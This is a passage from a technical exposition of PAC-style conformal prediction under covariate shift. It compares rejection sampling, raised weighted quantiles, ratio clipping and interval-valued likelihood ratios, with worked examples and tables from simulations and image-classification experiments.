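The raised quantile's advantage depends on knowing K² and the tail mean, which the tests do not use. A user who knows only B would have to set σ² to α(1 − α)B, and in Example B at m = 2,000 would get a prediction set containing all labels. The empirical Bernstein and betting tests respond to the observed losses, so they can benefit if the model's misses happen to fall where w is small, whereas the raised quantile always allows for the worst arrangement of misses. This difference matters more as m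 grows and the terms involving B shrink.

The methods also respond differently to an error in the scale of w. If all weights are 10% too low, the tests underestimate the risk by 10%, and a threshold certified at 5% may have a true risk of nearly 5.6%. The error does not change the weighted quantile, but the user would still compute γ from values of B, K² and Λ(α) that are too small.

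## How much calibration data is needed, and how the constructions compare

Under covariate shift, m calibration examples are only as useful as a smaller number of unshifted examples. How much smaller depends on the construction, but no construction avoids the loss entirely.

### Three effective sample sizes

Rejection sampling keeps m/B examples on average and treats them as an ordinary sample, so its effective sample size is m/B. For the raised weighted quantile, Pournaderi shows that the inflation is about the same as for an unshifted sample whose size is m divided by the tail mean of the ratio. A weighted quantile has effective sample size m/K² when the misses are unrelated to the ratio. This size also sets the scale of a lower bound on the error of any method that uses a single threshold.

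K² is at most the tail mean, which is at most B. The table shows the effective size of a 10,000-example calibration set on each scale, with α = 10% in Example A and 5% elsewhere. The smooth and normal shifts come from Pournaderi's experiment on repeated coin tosses.

| Effective size of 10,000 examples | Example A | Example B | Smooth shift, B ≈ 4 | Normal shift, B ≈ 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/B | 1,000 | 480 | 2,500 | 300 |
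| m/(tail mean) | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,500 | 770 |
| m/K² | 1,000 | 8,300 | 4,800 | 3,800 |

In Example A every target input has a ratio of 10, so the maximum, the tail mean and K² are all 10. In Example B only 1% of the target has the high ratio. That 1% has little effect on K², which averages over the whole target, but it makes up a fifth of the 5% that the tail mean averages over.

A larger effective size does not guarantee narrower sets, because rejection sampling uses the exact binomial distribution while the raised quantile relies on a looser inequality. In large samples, the two methods need margins of roughly

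z√(α(1 − α)B/m) and √(2 ln(1/δ) σ²/m),

where z is the normal quantile for confidence 1 − δ and σ² is the variance term of the raised quantile. For small α, the raised quantile therefore needs the smaller margin only if the tail mean is below about 0.45B at δ = 5%, or 0.59B at δ = 1%. The tail mean is 0.25B in Example B, 0.40B for the normal shift and 0.98B for the smooth shift.

### A lower bound for every threshold rule

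Pournaderi proves that part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose α is at most 50%, w never exceeds B, and m is at least B²/(4αK²). Take any rule that turns the calibration sample into one threshold for all inputs. The rule may use the true ratio and random numbers. Then there is a distribution of scores given inputs for which the target miscoverage differs from α, with probability at least 1/4, by at least

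γ = (1/(4√2)) · √(K²α(1 − α)/m).

A PAC method guards against miscoverage above α by making its sets larger than necessary, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting overcoverage. If the method meets its guarantee with δ ≤ 1/4, then for some distribution its miscoverage is at most α − γ with probability at least 1/2 − δ.

The proof compares two distributions that are hard to tell apart but need different thresholds. Let all scores lie between 0 and 1. Under the "flat" distribution, scores are uniform at every input, so the threshold 1 − α misses exactly a fraction α. Under the "tilted" distribution, a small fraction λw(x) of the probability below 1 − α moves above it. Since w averages K² over the target, the same threshold now has target miscoverage

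α + (1 − α)λK².

No single threshold suits both distributions. If γ is a quarter of the increase (1 − α)λK², every threshold has miscoverage of either at most α − γ under the flat distribution or at least α + γ under the tilted one.

The rule can choose well under both distributions only if the sample is enough to tell them apart. For a single source example, the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is λ²K²(1 − α)/α, and Pournaderi picks λ so that this equals 1/(2m). The probability of any event based on m examples then differs by at most 1/2 between the two distributions, so the rule has a substantial chance of choosing badly under one of them. With this choice, λ is proportional to 1/(K√m), so the difference in miscoverage, which is proportional to λK², shrinks only like K/√m.

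In Example A with m = 1,000 and α = 10%, the threshold 0.9 misses 10% of night labels under the flat distribution and 12.1% under the tilted one. Among about 100 night images, the user would expect 10 errors in the first case and 12 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3. Here γ is 0.5 percentage points. In Example B with m = 10,000, γ is 0.04 percentage points. The theorem applies in Example B once m reaches about 1,840. The factor 1/(4√2) makes these figures conservative, so the theorem is more useful for the scale √(K²α(1 − α)/m) than for the exact numbers.

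The theorem also requires that, at every input, the score can take any value in the same fixed interval, which is natural for absolute errors in regression. A classifier with finitely many labels has only finitely many possible scores at each input, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Pournaderi shows that this condition matters. If one group makes up exactly a fraction α of the target and its scores all lie above all other scores, a threshold between the two ranges misses exactly a fraction α of the target, whatever the labels are.

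When w is always 0 or B, as in Example A, K² equals B and both constructions match the bound's scale. They do not match it in Example B, where the bound's variance scale is K²α(1 − α) = 0.057 but the weighted quantile has a variance term of 0.24 if the model fails on the whole subgroup. The difference comes from the tail mean. Pournaderi proves that the weighted quantile has this variance in the worst case, but leaves open whether another method could avoid it.

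His later correction, which uses the fact that w averages one over the source, suggests that a method can avoid part of it in large samples. By his formula, the variance term of the corrected threshold in Example B is at most about 0.10, wherever the misses fall. This does not show whether a method can do the same in a finite sample, which may contain no subgroup members.

### Clipping the ratio

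Most of the loss in Example B comes from a ratio that affects 1% of the target. A user can reduce the loss by replacing w with min(w, B′) for some B′ below B, which introduces a small error.

1. Choose B′ and compute the weight that clipping removes, Δ = E_P[max(w − B′, 0)]. Since w averages one, this equals 1 − E_P[min(w, B′)].
2. Replace α with α − Δ.
3. Run either construction with the clipped ratio.

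In step 3, rejection sampling keeps each example with probability min(w/B′, 1). The raised-quantile method rescales the clipped ratio to average one, computes γ for it, and uses the level 1 − α + Δ + γ.

The rescaled clipped weights define a reweighted population slightly different from the target. The total variation distance between the two is at most Δ, so miscoverage also differs by at most Δ. If the sets miss at most α − Δ of the labels in the reweighted population, they miss at most α in the target.

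The table shows the effect in Example B with m = 2,000 and α = δ = 5%.

| Clip level B′ | Bias Δ | Rejection sampling: kept on average | Rejection sampling: misses permitted | Raised quantile: Δ + γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.99 (no clipping) | 0 | 95 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 397 | 9 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 1.0 point | 1,980 | 64 | 2.1 points |

Clipping at 1 reduces the largest rescaled ratio from 21 to 1.01. The resulting bias uses up one of the five percentage points of permitted miscoverage, but rejection sampling keeps 99% of the examples instead of 5%. The permitted misses rise from 1.1% to 3.2% of the kept sample. The raised-quantile construction gains less from clipping because it keeps the ordinary examples either way.

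Clipping loses its advantage as m grows, because the bias stays the same while the margin for sampling error shrinks. With 20,000 examples, the unclipped quantile must be inflated by 0.85 points, about as much as the bias alone at B′ = 5.

Δ can overstate the bias. Clipping at 5 in Example A removes half the total weight, but every night image loses the same proportion, so rescaling restores the original ratios and the true bias is zero.

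Comparing clip levels requires only w, m, α and δ, so the user can choose B′ before seeing any labels and the guarantee still holds. Trying several levels on the calibration scores and keeping the one with the narrowest sets would invalidate the guarantee, for the same reason that choosing among several scores would.

### Unbounded and learned ratios

Clipping also helps when no finite B exists. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, give a simple example. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and

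w(x) = 1/(2√x),

which grows without limit near zero. K² is infinite, so neither unclipped construction gives a usable guarantee. Ignoring the shift could cost up to 25 percentage points of coverage. But clipping at B′ removes a weight of only 1/(4B′).

Suppose the user knows this ratio and has 10,000 calibration examples, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. Clipping the ratio at 10 gives a bias of 2.5 percentage points, and Pournaderi's formula requires an inflation of 1.8 points. The user therefore runs the weighted quantile at 94.3% to get a PAC guarantee at 90%. Rejection sampling with the same clip level keeps about 975 examples and lets the sets miss about 6% of them, so the two methods give similar results here.

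Wang and Goel designed their method for users who have to learn the ratio. Ordinary least-squares fitting looks for the function w that minimizes

½ · (average of w² over source inputs) − (average of w over target inputs).

A few source inputs with extreme fitted values can dominate the average of squares. Wang and Goel therefore clip every candidate function at B′ before fitting, instead of clipping the fitted function afterwards. If the candidates include the true ratio w, the clipped candidate that minimizes the population loss is min(w, B′). They estimate the bias as one minus the average fitted ratio on a fresh sample of source inputs. Since the fitted ratio never exceeds B′, this estimate is stable even when w is unbounded.

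The last step is to run the weighted quantile at level 1 − α plus the estimated bias plus 5ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error. The required number of labelled calibration examples is of order

m ≈ [B′ ln(1/ε) + B′ ln(1/δ) + B′² ln(1/δ)] / ε².

Neither K² nor any higher moment of the true ratio appears in the formula. If the fit and the bias estimate are accurate enough, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2Δ + 12ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples. The upper limit rules out sets that are valid only because they are very large. The theorem assumes continuous scores, a bias of at most 1/2, and a family of candidate ratios that contains the true one.

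The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the required sample size grows but not when a sample is large enough. Even with a constant of one, it would require about 1.1 million labelled examples for B′ = 5, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. Example B, which has the same clip level but a known ratio, needs an inflation of only 1.2 points with 2,000 examples. Much of the difference arises because the proof behind the formula controls every threshold at once.

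In a test on wildlife photographs from the iWildCam dataset, a classifier had to recognize 182 species at camera locations it had not seen. Over 30 trials, the clipped method's coverage was more tightly concentrated around the 80% target than that of ordinary weighted conformal prediction, but its sets clearly undercovered at clip levels of 40 and 80. Thirty trials are enough to show a difference in spread but too few to check a guarantee at δ = 5%.

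### What happens when K² is infinite

When K² is infinite, the coverage of the unclipped weighted quantile still approaches the target, but more slowly than the usual 1/√m rate. Pournaderi derives this slower rate for one broad class of ratios.

Suppose the probability that w exceeds t falls like t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, and the scores of inputs with extreme ratios approach a fixed distribution. Then the coverage error shrinks roughly like m^(−(1 − 1/p)). For p = 3/2 this is m^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times at the m^(−1/2) rate.

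The reason is that a single example can matter even in a large sample. One of Pournaderi's test cases has uniform source inputs and w(x) = x^(−2/3)/3, which corresponds to p = 3/2. In half of all samples of 10,000, the largest weight exceeds about 200, or 2% of the total weight. In one sample in ten, it exceeds about 690, or more than 6%. A low score on such an example pulls the threshold down and makes the sets undercover, while a high score makes them too large.

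In the limit, the coverage error follows a non-normal stable distribution with infinite variance. Its long tail can be on either side. With a 90% target and p = 3/2, if half of the extreme inputs have scores inside the set, most large errors are overcoverage. If the model predicts nearly all of the extreme inputs well, most large errors are undercoverage, which is worse for the user.

Inflations based on a normal approximation are therefore invalid. They rely on a variance estimate, which here keeps growing with the sample size instead of converging. A user might not notice, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate of K². The finite-sample guarantees with clipping remain valid because they do not rely on a normal limit.

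Wang and Goel's example is the boundary case, p = 2. The limiting distribution is still normal, but the error shrinks like √(ln m/m) instead of 1/√m.

The same problem arises in importance sampling, which predates conformal prediction and estimates an average under one distribution from weighted draws from another. Its estimates are known to be unreliable when a few weights dominate. Pournaderi describes his results as the conformal calibration counterpart of Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), which studies the sample sizes that importance sampling requires.

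### Which sets are narrowest when large ratios are rare

These comparisons all concern miscoverage, but users mostly care about the size of the sets. Pournaderi measured their widths in simulated regression problems with five input variables, a least-squares model and the absolute error as the score. He drew 600 calibration samples for each setting, with α = 5%, δ = 5% or 1%, and m = 2,000, 5,000 or 20,000. Three of the four shifts, including Example B, over-represent a rare subgroup, and the fourth is the normal shift.

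The table gives the median extra width at δ = 5%, relative to the uncorrected weighted quantile. The raised quantile uses the Bentkus inequality. Pournaderi chose the clip levels in advance from the known distribution of w.

| Shift and m | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped | Raised quantile | Raised quantile, clipped | Total variation correction | Weighted test, Hoeffding–Bentkus |
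|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example B, 2,000 | 37% | 12% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 57% |
| Example B, 5,000 | 18% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 27% |
| Example B, 20,000 | 8% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Normal, 2,000 | 75% | 28% | 40% | 38% | unusable | 101% |
| Normal, 5,000 | 24% | 15% | 18% | 18% | unusable | 35% |
| Normal, 20,000 | 10% | 7% | 8% | 8% | unusable | 15% |

Without clipping, the raised quantile gave narrower sets than rejection sampling in every setting where both were usable. When both were clipped, rejection sampling gave narrower sets for small samples. At m = 2,000, its sets were 1 to 2 percentage points narrower for the rare subgroups and 10 to 21 points narrower for the normal shift. Only the difference for the normal shift is clearly meaningful, because the standard errors of the median widths reached several points at this sample size.

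At m = 20,000, the raised quantile gave the narrowest prediction sets in seven of the eight combinations of shift and δ. Its advantage was clear only for the two subgroup shifts with B ≈ 21, where it led by 1 to 2.5 points. In the other three of those seven combinations, it led by at most 0.2 points.

The total variation correction did surprisingly well for a method that leaves the sample unweighted. It gave the narrowest prediction sets in five of the twelve subgroup settings with m up to 5,000. In these shifts, clipping at 1 removes nearly all of the reweighting, so clipped rejection sampling and the total variation correction are almost the same method. However, the correction's bias does not shrink as m grows. For Example B at δ = 5%, the large-sample formulas predict that the raised quantile with Bernstein's inequality starts to give narrower sets than the correction at about 7,500 examples.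 The correction is unusable for the normal shift, where the total variation distance is 38%.

The α/B correction ranked last or nearly last in almost every setting. Where it was usable, its sets were 1.7 to 2.3 times as wide as the uncorrected ones.

Clipping also makes the coverage of rejection sampling less variable. When a subgroup made up 2% of the target and m = 2,000, clipping at 1 reduced the standard deviation of that coverage from 1.35 points to about the raised quantile's 0.36 points. Rejection sampling then discards only about one example in fifty, so two analysts with the same data would also get similar sets.

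### Smooth shifts and public datasets

Rejection sampling does better when large ratios are common in the target. In the smooth-shift simulations with m = 2,000, its sets were 5% to 12% wider than the uncorrected ones, compared with 7% to 16% for the raised quantile and 7% to 17% for the Hoeffding–Bentkus test. Clipping did not help because much of the target had ratios near the maximum, and reducing them would have added too much bias.

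Pournaderi also compared the methods on four public regression datasets with artificial shifts, at α = 10% and δ = 5%. Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest sets on all four original shifts.

| Dataset | Calibration examples | B | Tail mean | Extra width: rejection sampling, clipped | Extra width: raised quantile, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 3,000 | 58 | 31 | 35% | 42% |
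| Abalone | 2,000 | 44 | 21 | 51% | 75% |
| Concrete strength | 500 | 7 | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Power plant output | 4,000 | 13 | 7 | 8% | 9% |

The tail mean is at least about half of B in each dataset, so the large-sample rule also favours rejection sampling. When Pournaderi weakened the shifts until B was 4, the difference between the two clipped methods fell to about two points or less on the three larger datasets. The difference was still 9 points on the concrete data, which had only 500 calibration examples.

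### What the comparison leaves out

The main comparison gives the raised quantile and the clipped methods exact values of the moments they need. Users often have to estimate these from unlabelled source inputs, whereas unclipped rejection sampling requires only w and B. Pournaderi repeated part of the comparison with estimated moments and confidence bounds. For Example B, the extra widths were:

| Unlabelled source inputs | Raised quantile, m = 5,000 | Rejection sampling, m = 5,000 | Raised quantile, m = 20,000 | Rejection sampling, m = 20,000 |
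|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 19% | 7% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 13% | 18% | 6% | 8% |

Neither method uses clipping in this table. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, rejection sampling is better even at m = 20,000, so the raised quantile's large-sample advantage also requires plenty of unlabelled data. Clipping does not solve the problem, because the user has to estimate its bias from the same few subgroup members. The total variation correction has the same difficulty, since the total variation distance equals the weight that clipping at 1 removes. For the smooth shift, estimating the moments made almost no difference.

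Pournaderi tested his own method against its competitors and left out the betting p-value. All of the experiments are regression problems, and every comparison between methods assumes that the ratio is known exactly. The results are therefore better evidence of how each method responds to B, the tail mean, and m than of which method would perform best on a new problem.

With these reservations, the results suggest the following choices for a known ratio.

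| Shift | A few thousand calibration examples | About 20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is 0 or one constant, as in Example A | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling |
| The tail mean is more than about half of B | Rejection sampling, with clipping if the very largest ratios are rare | Rejection sampling |
| Large ratios affect much less than a fraction α of the target, as in Example B | Total variation correction, or rejection sampling clipped near 1 | Raised quantile if the moments are known or unlabelled source inputs are plentiful; otherwise rejection sampling |
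| The ratio has a long tail and the total variation distance exceeds α, as in the normal shift | Clipped rejection sampling | Clipped rejection sampling or the raised quantile |
| The ratio has no upper bound | Either method, with clipping | Either method, with clipping |

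## Likelihood ratios known only up to an interval

Suppose the user no longer knows the likelihood ratio w exactly at each calibration input, but has a lower and an upper value for it:

w_lo(X_i) ≤ w(X_i) ≤ w_hi(X_i) for i = 1, …, m.

Suppose also that all m statements hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ_w. Park and colleagues show that rejection sampling still gives a finite-sample guarantee if the user computes the binomial bound for the least favourable ratios in the intervals.

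If the true ratios lie in the intervals, the least favourable ratios give a bound at least as high as the true ones would. The resulting threshold is then at least as high as the one from exact rejection sampling, which fails with probability at most δ_C. So the sets can miss too many labels only if some interval is wrong or exact rejection sampling would have failed:

Pr( L_Q(C) > α ) ≤ δ_C + δ_w.

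The two events need not be independent. A user who wants 95% confidence overall can set both δ_C and δ_w to 2.5%. With 1,000 kept examples and α = 10%, this lowers the number of permitted errors only from 84 to 81. The width of the intervals usually has a much larger effect.

### The worst case for each example

Exact rejection sampling keeps example i if its random number U_i is at most w(X_i)/B. When the ratio is known only up to an interval, there are three possibilities:

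- If U_i ≤ w_lo(X_i)/B, the example stays whatever its true ratio is.
- If U_i > w_hi(X_i)/B, it goes whatever its true ratio is.
- If U_i lies between the two, the outcome depends on the unknown ratio.

The worst case keeps an undecided example if the prediction set misses its label and discards it if the set covers its label. To see why, consider how one more example changes the Clopper–Pearson bound. A missed example adds one to both the errors and the sample size. If n − 1 trials contain at most k − 1 errors, then n trials contain at most k, whatever the last trial brings. Hence

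F(k − 1; n − 1, θ) ≤ F(k; n, θ),

so the bound for k errors in n trials is at least as high as the bound for k − 1 errors in n − 1. A covered example adds one to the sample size only, and more trials with the same number of errors can never raise the bound.

The user can therefore find the worst case by looking at each example once, without trying all combinations of ratios. This gives the algorithm that Park and colleagues call PS-W:

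1. Draw U_1, …, U_m once, and let B be an upper bound on all the ratios.
2. Start with the highest candidate threshold.
3. Give every missed example its upper ratio and every covered example its lower ratio. Keep the examples with U_i at most their assigned ratio divided by B.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from the kept examples at confidence 1 − δ_C. If it is at most α, move to the next lower threshold and repeat step 3.
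5. At the first failure, stop and return the last threshold that passed, or all labels if none did.

Lowering the threshold changes the kept sample because it turns covered examples into missed ones. Each such change can only raise the bound, so if one threshold fails, every lower threshold fails too.

### Ten calibration examples

In a hypothetical calibration set of ten images, four are night images with ratios between 1.5 and 2.0, and six are day images with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8. The true ratios, unknown to the user, are 1.6 for night images and 0.6 for day images. With B = 2, a night image is certain to be kept if U is at most 0.75. A day image is certain to be kept if U is at most 0.25 and certain to be rejected if U exceeds 0.40.

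| Example | Score | Type | U | Outcome under the intervals | Outcome under the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | day | 0.35 | undecided | goes |
| 2 | 0.90 | night | 0.60 | stays | stays |
| 3 | 0.80 | night | 0.78 | undecided | stays |
| 4 | 0.70 | day | 0.10 | stays | stays |
| 5 | 0.60 | night | 0.20 | stays | stays |
| 6 | 0.50 | day | 0.90 | goes | goes |
| 7 | 0.40 | day | 0.28 | undecided | stays |
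| 8 | 0.30 | night | 0.50 | stays | stays |
| 9 | 0.20 | day | 0.15 | stays | stays |
| 10 | 0.10 | day | 0.70 | goes | goes |

So small a sample can only support a weak guarantee, so let α = 40% and δ_C = 20%.

| Threshold | Examples missed | Errors among kept, true ratios | Bound, true ratios | Errors among kept, worst case | Bound, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 of 7 | 21% | 0 of 5 | 28% |
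| 0.90 | 1 | 0 of 7 | 21% | 1 of 6 | 42% |
| 0.80 | 1, 2 | 1 of 7 | 37% | 2 of 6 | 59% |
| 0.70 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 of 7 | 52% | not reached | not reached |

The user could lower the threshold to 0.80 with the true ratios, but the search stops at 0.95 when only the intervals are known. At 0.90, the sets miss example 1. The true ratio would have removed this example, but in the worst case it stays and counts as an error. The worst case also drops examples 3 and 7, which would have supported the lower threshold.

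The intervals can also discard useful information. Suppose the operator in Example A has 100 night images and knows only that the ratio at night lies between 8 and 12.5. Plain rejection sampling needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, so it would keep all 100 images, and at α = 10% and δ_C = 5% the sets may miss four of them. The interval method with B = 12.5 always keeps a missed night image but keeps a covered one with probability 0.64. About 65 images remain, and the sets may miss only two. The interval method discards images because its worst case may assign different ratios to two identical night images.

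It also does not use the fact that w has mean one under the source distribution. Park and colleagues considered limiting the sum of the ratios for this reason, which would rule out some of the worst cases. They left out this constraint because it makes the worst case hard to compute exactly.

### Building intervals with a classifier

To obtain the intervals, Park and colleagues first train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no labels of the original kind. If half of its training inputs come from each distribution, the ideal classifier gives x a probability of

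g(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

of coming from the source. Then 1/g(x) − 1 = q(x)/p(x), which is the likelihood ratio. An input with g(x) = 0.25, for example, has a ratio of 3.

A trained network is not the ideal classifier, and it may overfit, so they don't use its ratios directly. They use them to sort inputs into K bins and then estimate the ratio in each bin from fresh unlabelled inputs. The number of source inputs that fall in a bin is binomial, and so is the number of target inputs. Clopper–Pearson bounds therefore give an interval from p_lo to p_hi for the bin's share of the source, and one from q_lo to q_hi for its share of the target. The last step widens both intervals by a constant E, which allows for variation inside the bin, and divides:

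w_lo = max(q_lo − E, 0) / (p_hi + E)

w_hi = (q_hi + E) / max(p_lo − E, 0)

If the last denominator is zero, the upper value is infinite. Every input in the bin gets the same interval, and B is the largest upper value over all bins.

Suppose the user has 50,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and a bin contains 5,000 of the source inputs and 10,000 of the target inputs. The simple estimate of the ratio is 2. With ten bins and δ_w = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the bin's share of the source lies between 9.3% and 10.7%, and its share of the target between 19.1% and 20.9%. The interval for the ratio then depends on E:

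| E | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 to 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 1.76 to 2.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.55 to 2.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 5.97 |

The interval also depends on sample size. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, the same shares and E = 0, it runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, even at the much weaker δ_w = 2.5%.

The published formula uses four one-sided bounds per bin, and Park and colleagues give each a failure probability of δ_w/(2K). Strictly, each should be δ_w/(4K) so that the total over all K bins is δ_w, but this hardly matters in practice. In the example with E = 0.001, the correction moves the upper value from 2.27 to 2.28.

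They also compute B from the same calibration inputs that they later accept or reject, whereas the proof for rejection sampling takes B as fixed in advance. They state that the guarantee carries over to an estimated B, but give no separate proof. Using other unlabelled source inputs for the intervals avoids this issue.

### What the smoothness constant assumes

With E = 0, the intervals are valid for the average ratio in each bin. The guarantee requires them to contain the ratio at each calibration input, and E is meant to cover the difference. The assumption is that for every x in a bin j with volume v_j, p(x)·v_j is within E of the bin's source share and q(x)·v_j is within E of its target share. The volume cancels in the ratio.

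This can hold for small bins if the densities are smooth. Suppose the inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions, and the densities are close to one and change by at most one per unit of distance. To keep E at a tenth of a typical bin's share, the bins need sides of length 0.1, so filling the cube takes 10^d bins. The experiments below use 2,048 features, which makes such a grid infeasible.

The classifier's bins replace the grid, but they are not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption, because inputs with similar classifier outputs can lie far apart and have very different densities. Park and colleagues hope that the ratio is roughly constant within each bin, which would be enough. They call computing E intractable because it would require estimating a density in 2,048 dimensions and integrating it over each bin. They set E to 0.001, but E = 0 also kept errors below the target in their experiments.

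In Example B, a small E can produce an interval far below the subgroup's true ratio of 20.99. Suppose a perfect classifier sorts the inputs into ten bins with equal numbers of source inputs, and the whole subgroup falls in the top bin. That bin holds 10% of the source and 10.9% of the target, so its average ratio is 1.09. With 50,000 inputs from each distribution and E = 0.001, its interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.27. If the prediction sets miss the whole subgroup, the method counts these misses as at most 0.06% of the target instead of 1.05%. E would have to be about 0.08 for the interval to contain 20.99, which would make all ten intervals too wide to be useful.

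A bin with a tenth of the source cannot have an average ratio above 10, because its share of the target is at most one. Bins with equal shares of the source therefore keep B small, as clipping does. Clipping also subtracts the resulting bias from α, which the binning method does not do.

Variation in the ratio inside a bin is harmless if the misses there are unrelated to it, since the average ratio then gives the right total weight. It causes undercoverage when the model does worst on the inputs with the highest ratios in the bin. The user can look for such variation by splitting the bins further and checking whether the estimated ratios differ between the smaller bins. This can reveal a problem but cannot establish a value of E, because any finite set of inputs is compatible with further variation inside the smaller bins.

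### When source and target images do not overlap

When the source contains only clean photographs and the target only corrupted ones, Park and colleagues compute the ratio on learned features, the 2,048 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The ratio describes how much more often a set of feature values occurs among corrupted images than among clean ones. Source and target features can overlap even when the images do not, particularly because Park and colleagues train the network to make the features hard to tell apart.

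Source and target images can have overlapping features but different label distributions given those features. Suppose that clean and corrupted images produce a certain feature vector equally often, so the ratio there is 1 and even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish source from target. Among images with these features, 95% of the clean ones are turtles but only 70% of the corrupted ones are, because the corruption causes the network to produce turtle-like features for other animals. A prediction set of {turtle} misses 5% of these clean images and 30% of these corrupted ones, and even an accurate interval for the feature ratio cannot correct this.

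The problem can arise even when covariate shift holds for the raw images. If the network maps two kinds of image with different labels to the same features, changing the proportions of the two kinds changes the distribution of labels given those features. In these cases, only labelled target examples can show whether the guarantee holds.

### The 2022 experiments

Park and colleagues presented tests of the method on image classifiers in 2022. They trained a 101-layer convolutional network, ResNet101, for each pair of source and target. Some pairs came from DomainNet, a dataset of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The source was the mixture of all six styles and the target was either the same mixture or a single style, so these targets lay within the source. Two other pairs used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as the source. One target consisted of images with 13 kinds of synthetic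 corruption at five levels of severity, and the other of images with small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier.

The experiments used m = 50,000 for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet, with α = 10% and δ = 10⁻⁵ split equally between δ_C and δ_w. The results below are averages over 100 random trials, with the error rate given first and the number of labels per set second.

| Target | No correction | Weighted conformal | Plain rejection sampling | PS-W |
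|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.4%, 10.6 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 9.7%, 28.2 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Clip art | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 8.0%, 19.4 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 8.5%, 202.6 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 6.1%, 35.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 4.9%, 13.9 |

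Weighted conformal prediction and plain rejection sampling used the classifier's ratios without intervals. With correct ratios, weighted conformal prediction would have an average error of at most 10%. Its average errors exceeded 11%, which indicates that either the estimated ratios were wrong or the distribution of labels given features differed between source and target. These averages are not evidence about the difference between marginal and PAC guarantees.

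PS-W kept the average error below 10% on every shift, but the intervals made the sets larger. Even without a shift, its sets contained 17.0 labels instead of 10.5, because an interval around a ratio of one still has some width. On infographics, the sets contained more than 200 of the 345 labels. The classifier was wrong on 71% of these images, so any valid sets would have been large.

A variant that used each bin's estimated ratio without an interval had an average error of 10.5% on sketches, 10.3% on paintings and 10.7% on infographics, so it missed the target on these three shifts. PS-W's sets contained 1.2 to 2.3 times as many labels as this variant's.

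On ImageNet, plain rejection sampling returned all 1,000 labels, as the binomial rule does at these settings if fewer than 110 examples remain. Park and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's uncalibrated ratios. Binning helped here because it averaged out extreme estimates. A synthetic test with a known ratio showed the same effect. Its inputs had 2,048 dimensions, and the source and target differed only in the standard deviation of the first, which was 5 in the source and 1 in the target. At α = 1%, plain rejection sampling worked well with the true ratio, but with the classifier's ratios its sets were so large that they almost always contained the true label. PS-W gave smaller sets and still kept the error below 1%.

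These 100 trials cannot verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. If a method never fails in 100 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3%. Verifying 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials were also not fully independent, since they drew on the same pool of images. PS-W's average errors in these trials were 2 to 5 percentage points below the target.

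### Weighted quantiles with interval ratios

The same worst case works for the raised weighted quantile. Pournaderi replaces the share of calibration weight at or below a threshold t with

F_robust(t) = A(t) / (A(t) + C(t)),

where A(t) is the sum of the lower ratios of the covered examples and C(t) is the sum of the upper ratios of the missed ones. In the sample of ten, sets with a threshold of 0.80 miss 22% of the weight under the true ratios and 29% under the worst case.

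The threshold is the smallest t for which F_robust(t) is at least 1 − α + γ. F_robust never exceeds the share computed with the true ratios, so the threshold is at least as high as the exact raised quantile and has the same PAC guarantee. The user computes γ with the largest upper ratio in place of B and adds to δ the probability that the intervals miss the true ratios. Pournaderi assumes that the intervals come from data separate from the calibration sample.

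In Example A, with 1,000 calibration images and a likelihood ratio known only to lie between 8 and 12.5 at night, γ is 9.1 percentage points at α = 10% and δ = 5%. The sets are then not allowed to miss any of 100 night images, while the robust rejection-sampling method allows two misses.

The user can calculate a limit on the extra conservatism from the intervals alone:

ρ = Σ (w_hi(X_i) − w_lo(X_i)) / Σ w_lo(X_i).

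Pournaderi proves that the robust threshold is no higher than the exact-ratio quantile at a level raised by a further 2ρ. Since ρ does not depend on the labels, the user can decide whether the intervals are narrow enough before collecting any.

This limit can be very loose. If every interval extends 10% to either side of the true ratio, ρ is 22% and the limit on the extra level is 44 percentage points, which is too large to be useful at α = 5%. The actual loss is 0.9 points, because a robust quantile at 95% leaves out 4.1% of the true weight instead of 5%. The limit is high because it allows for all the uncertainty to fall on the missed examples, whereas here the uncertainty is spread evenly and the misses are a small part of the total. A more useful check, once the labels are available, is to compute the threshold with the ratios most favourable to coverage and again with the least favourable.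 If the intervals are correct, the exact-ratio threshold lies between the two.

### Ratios that also depend on the label

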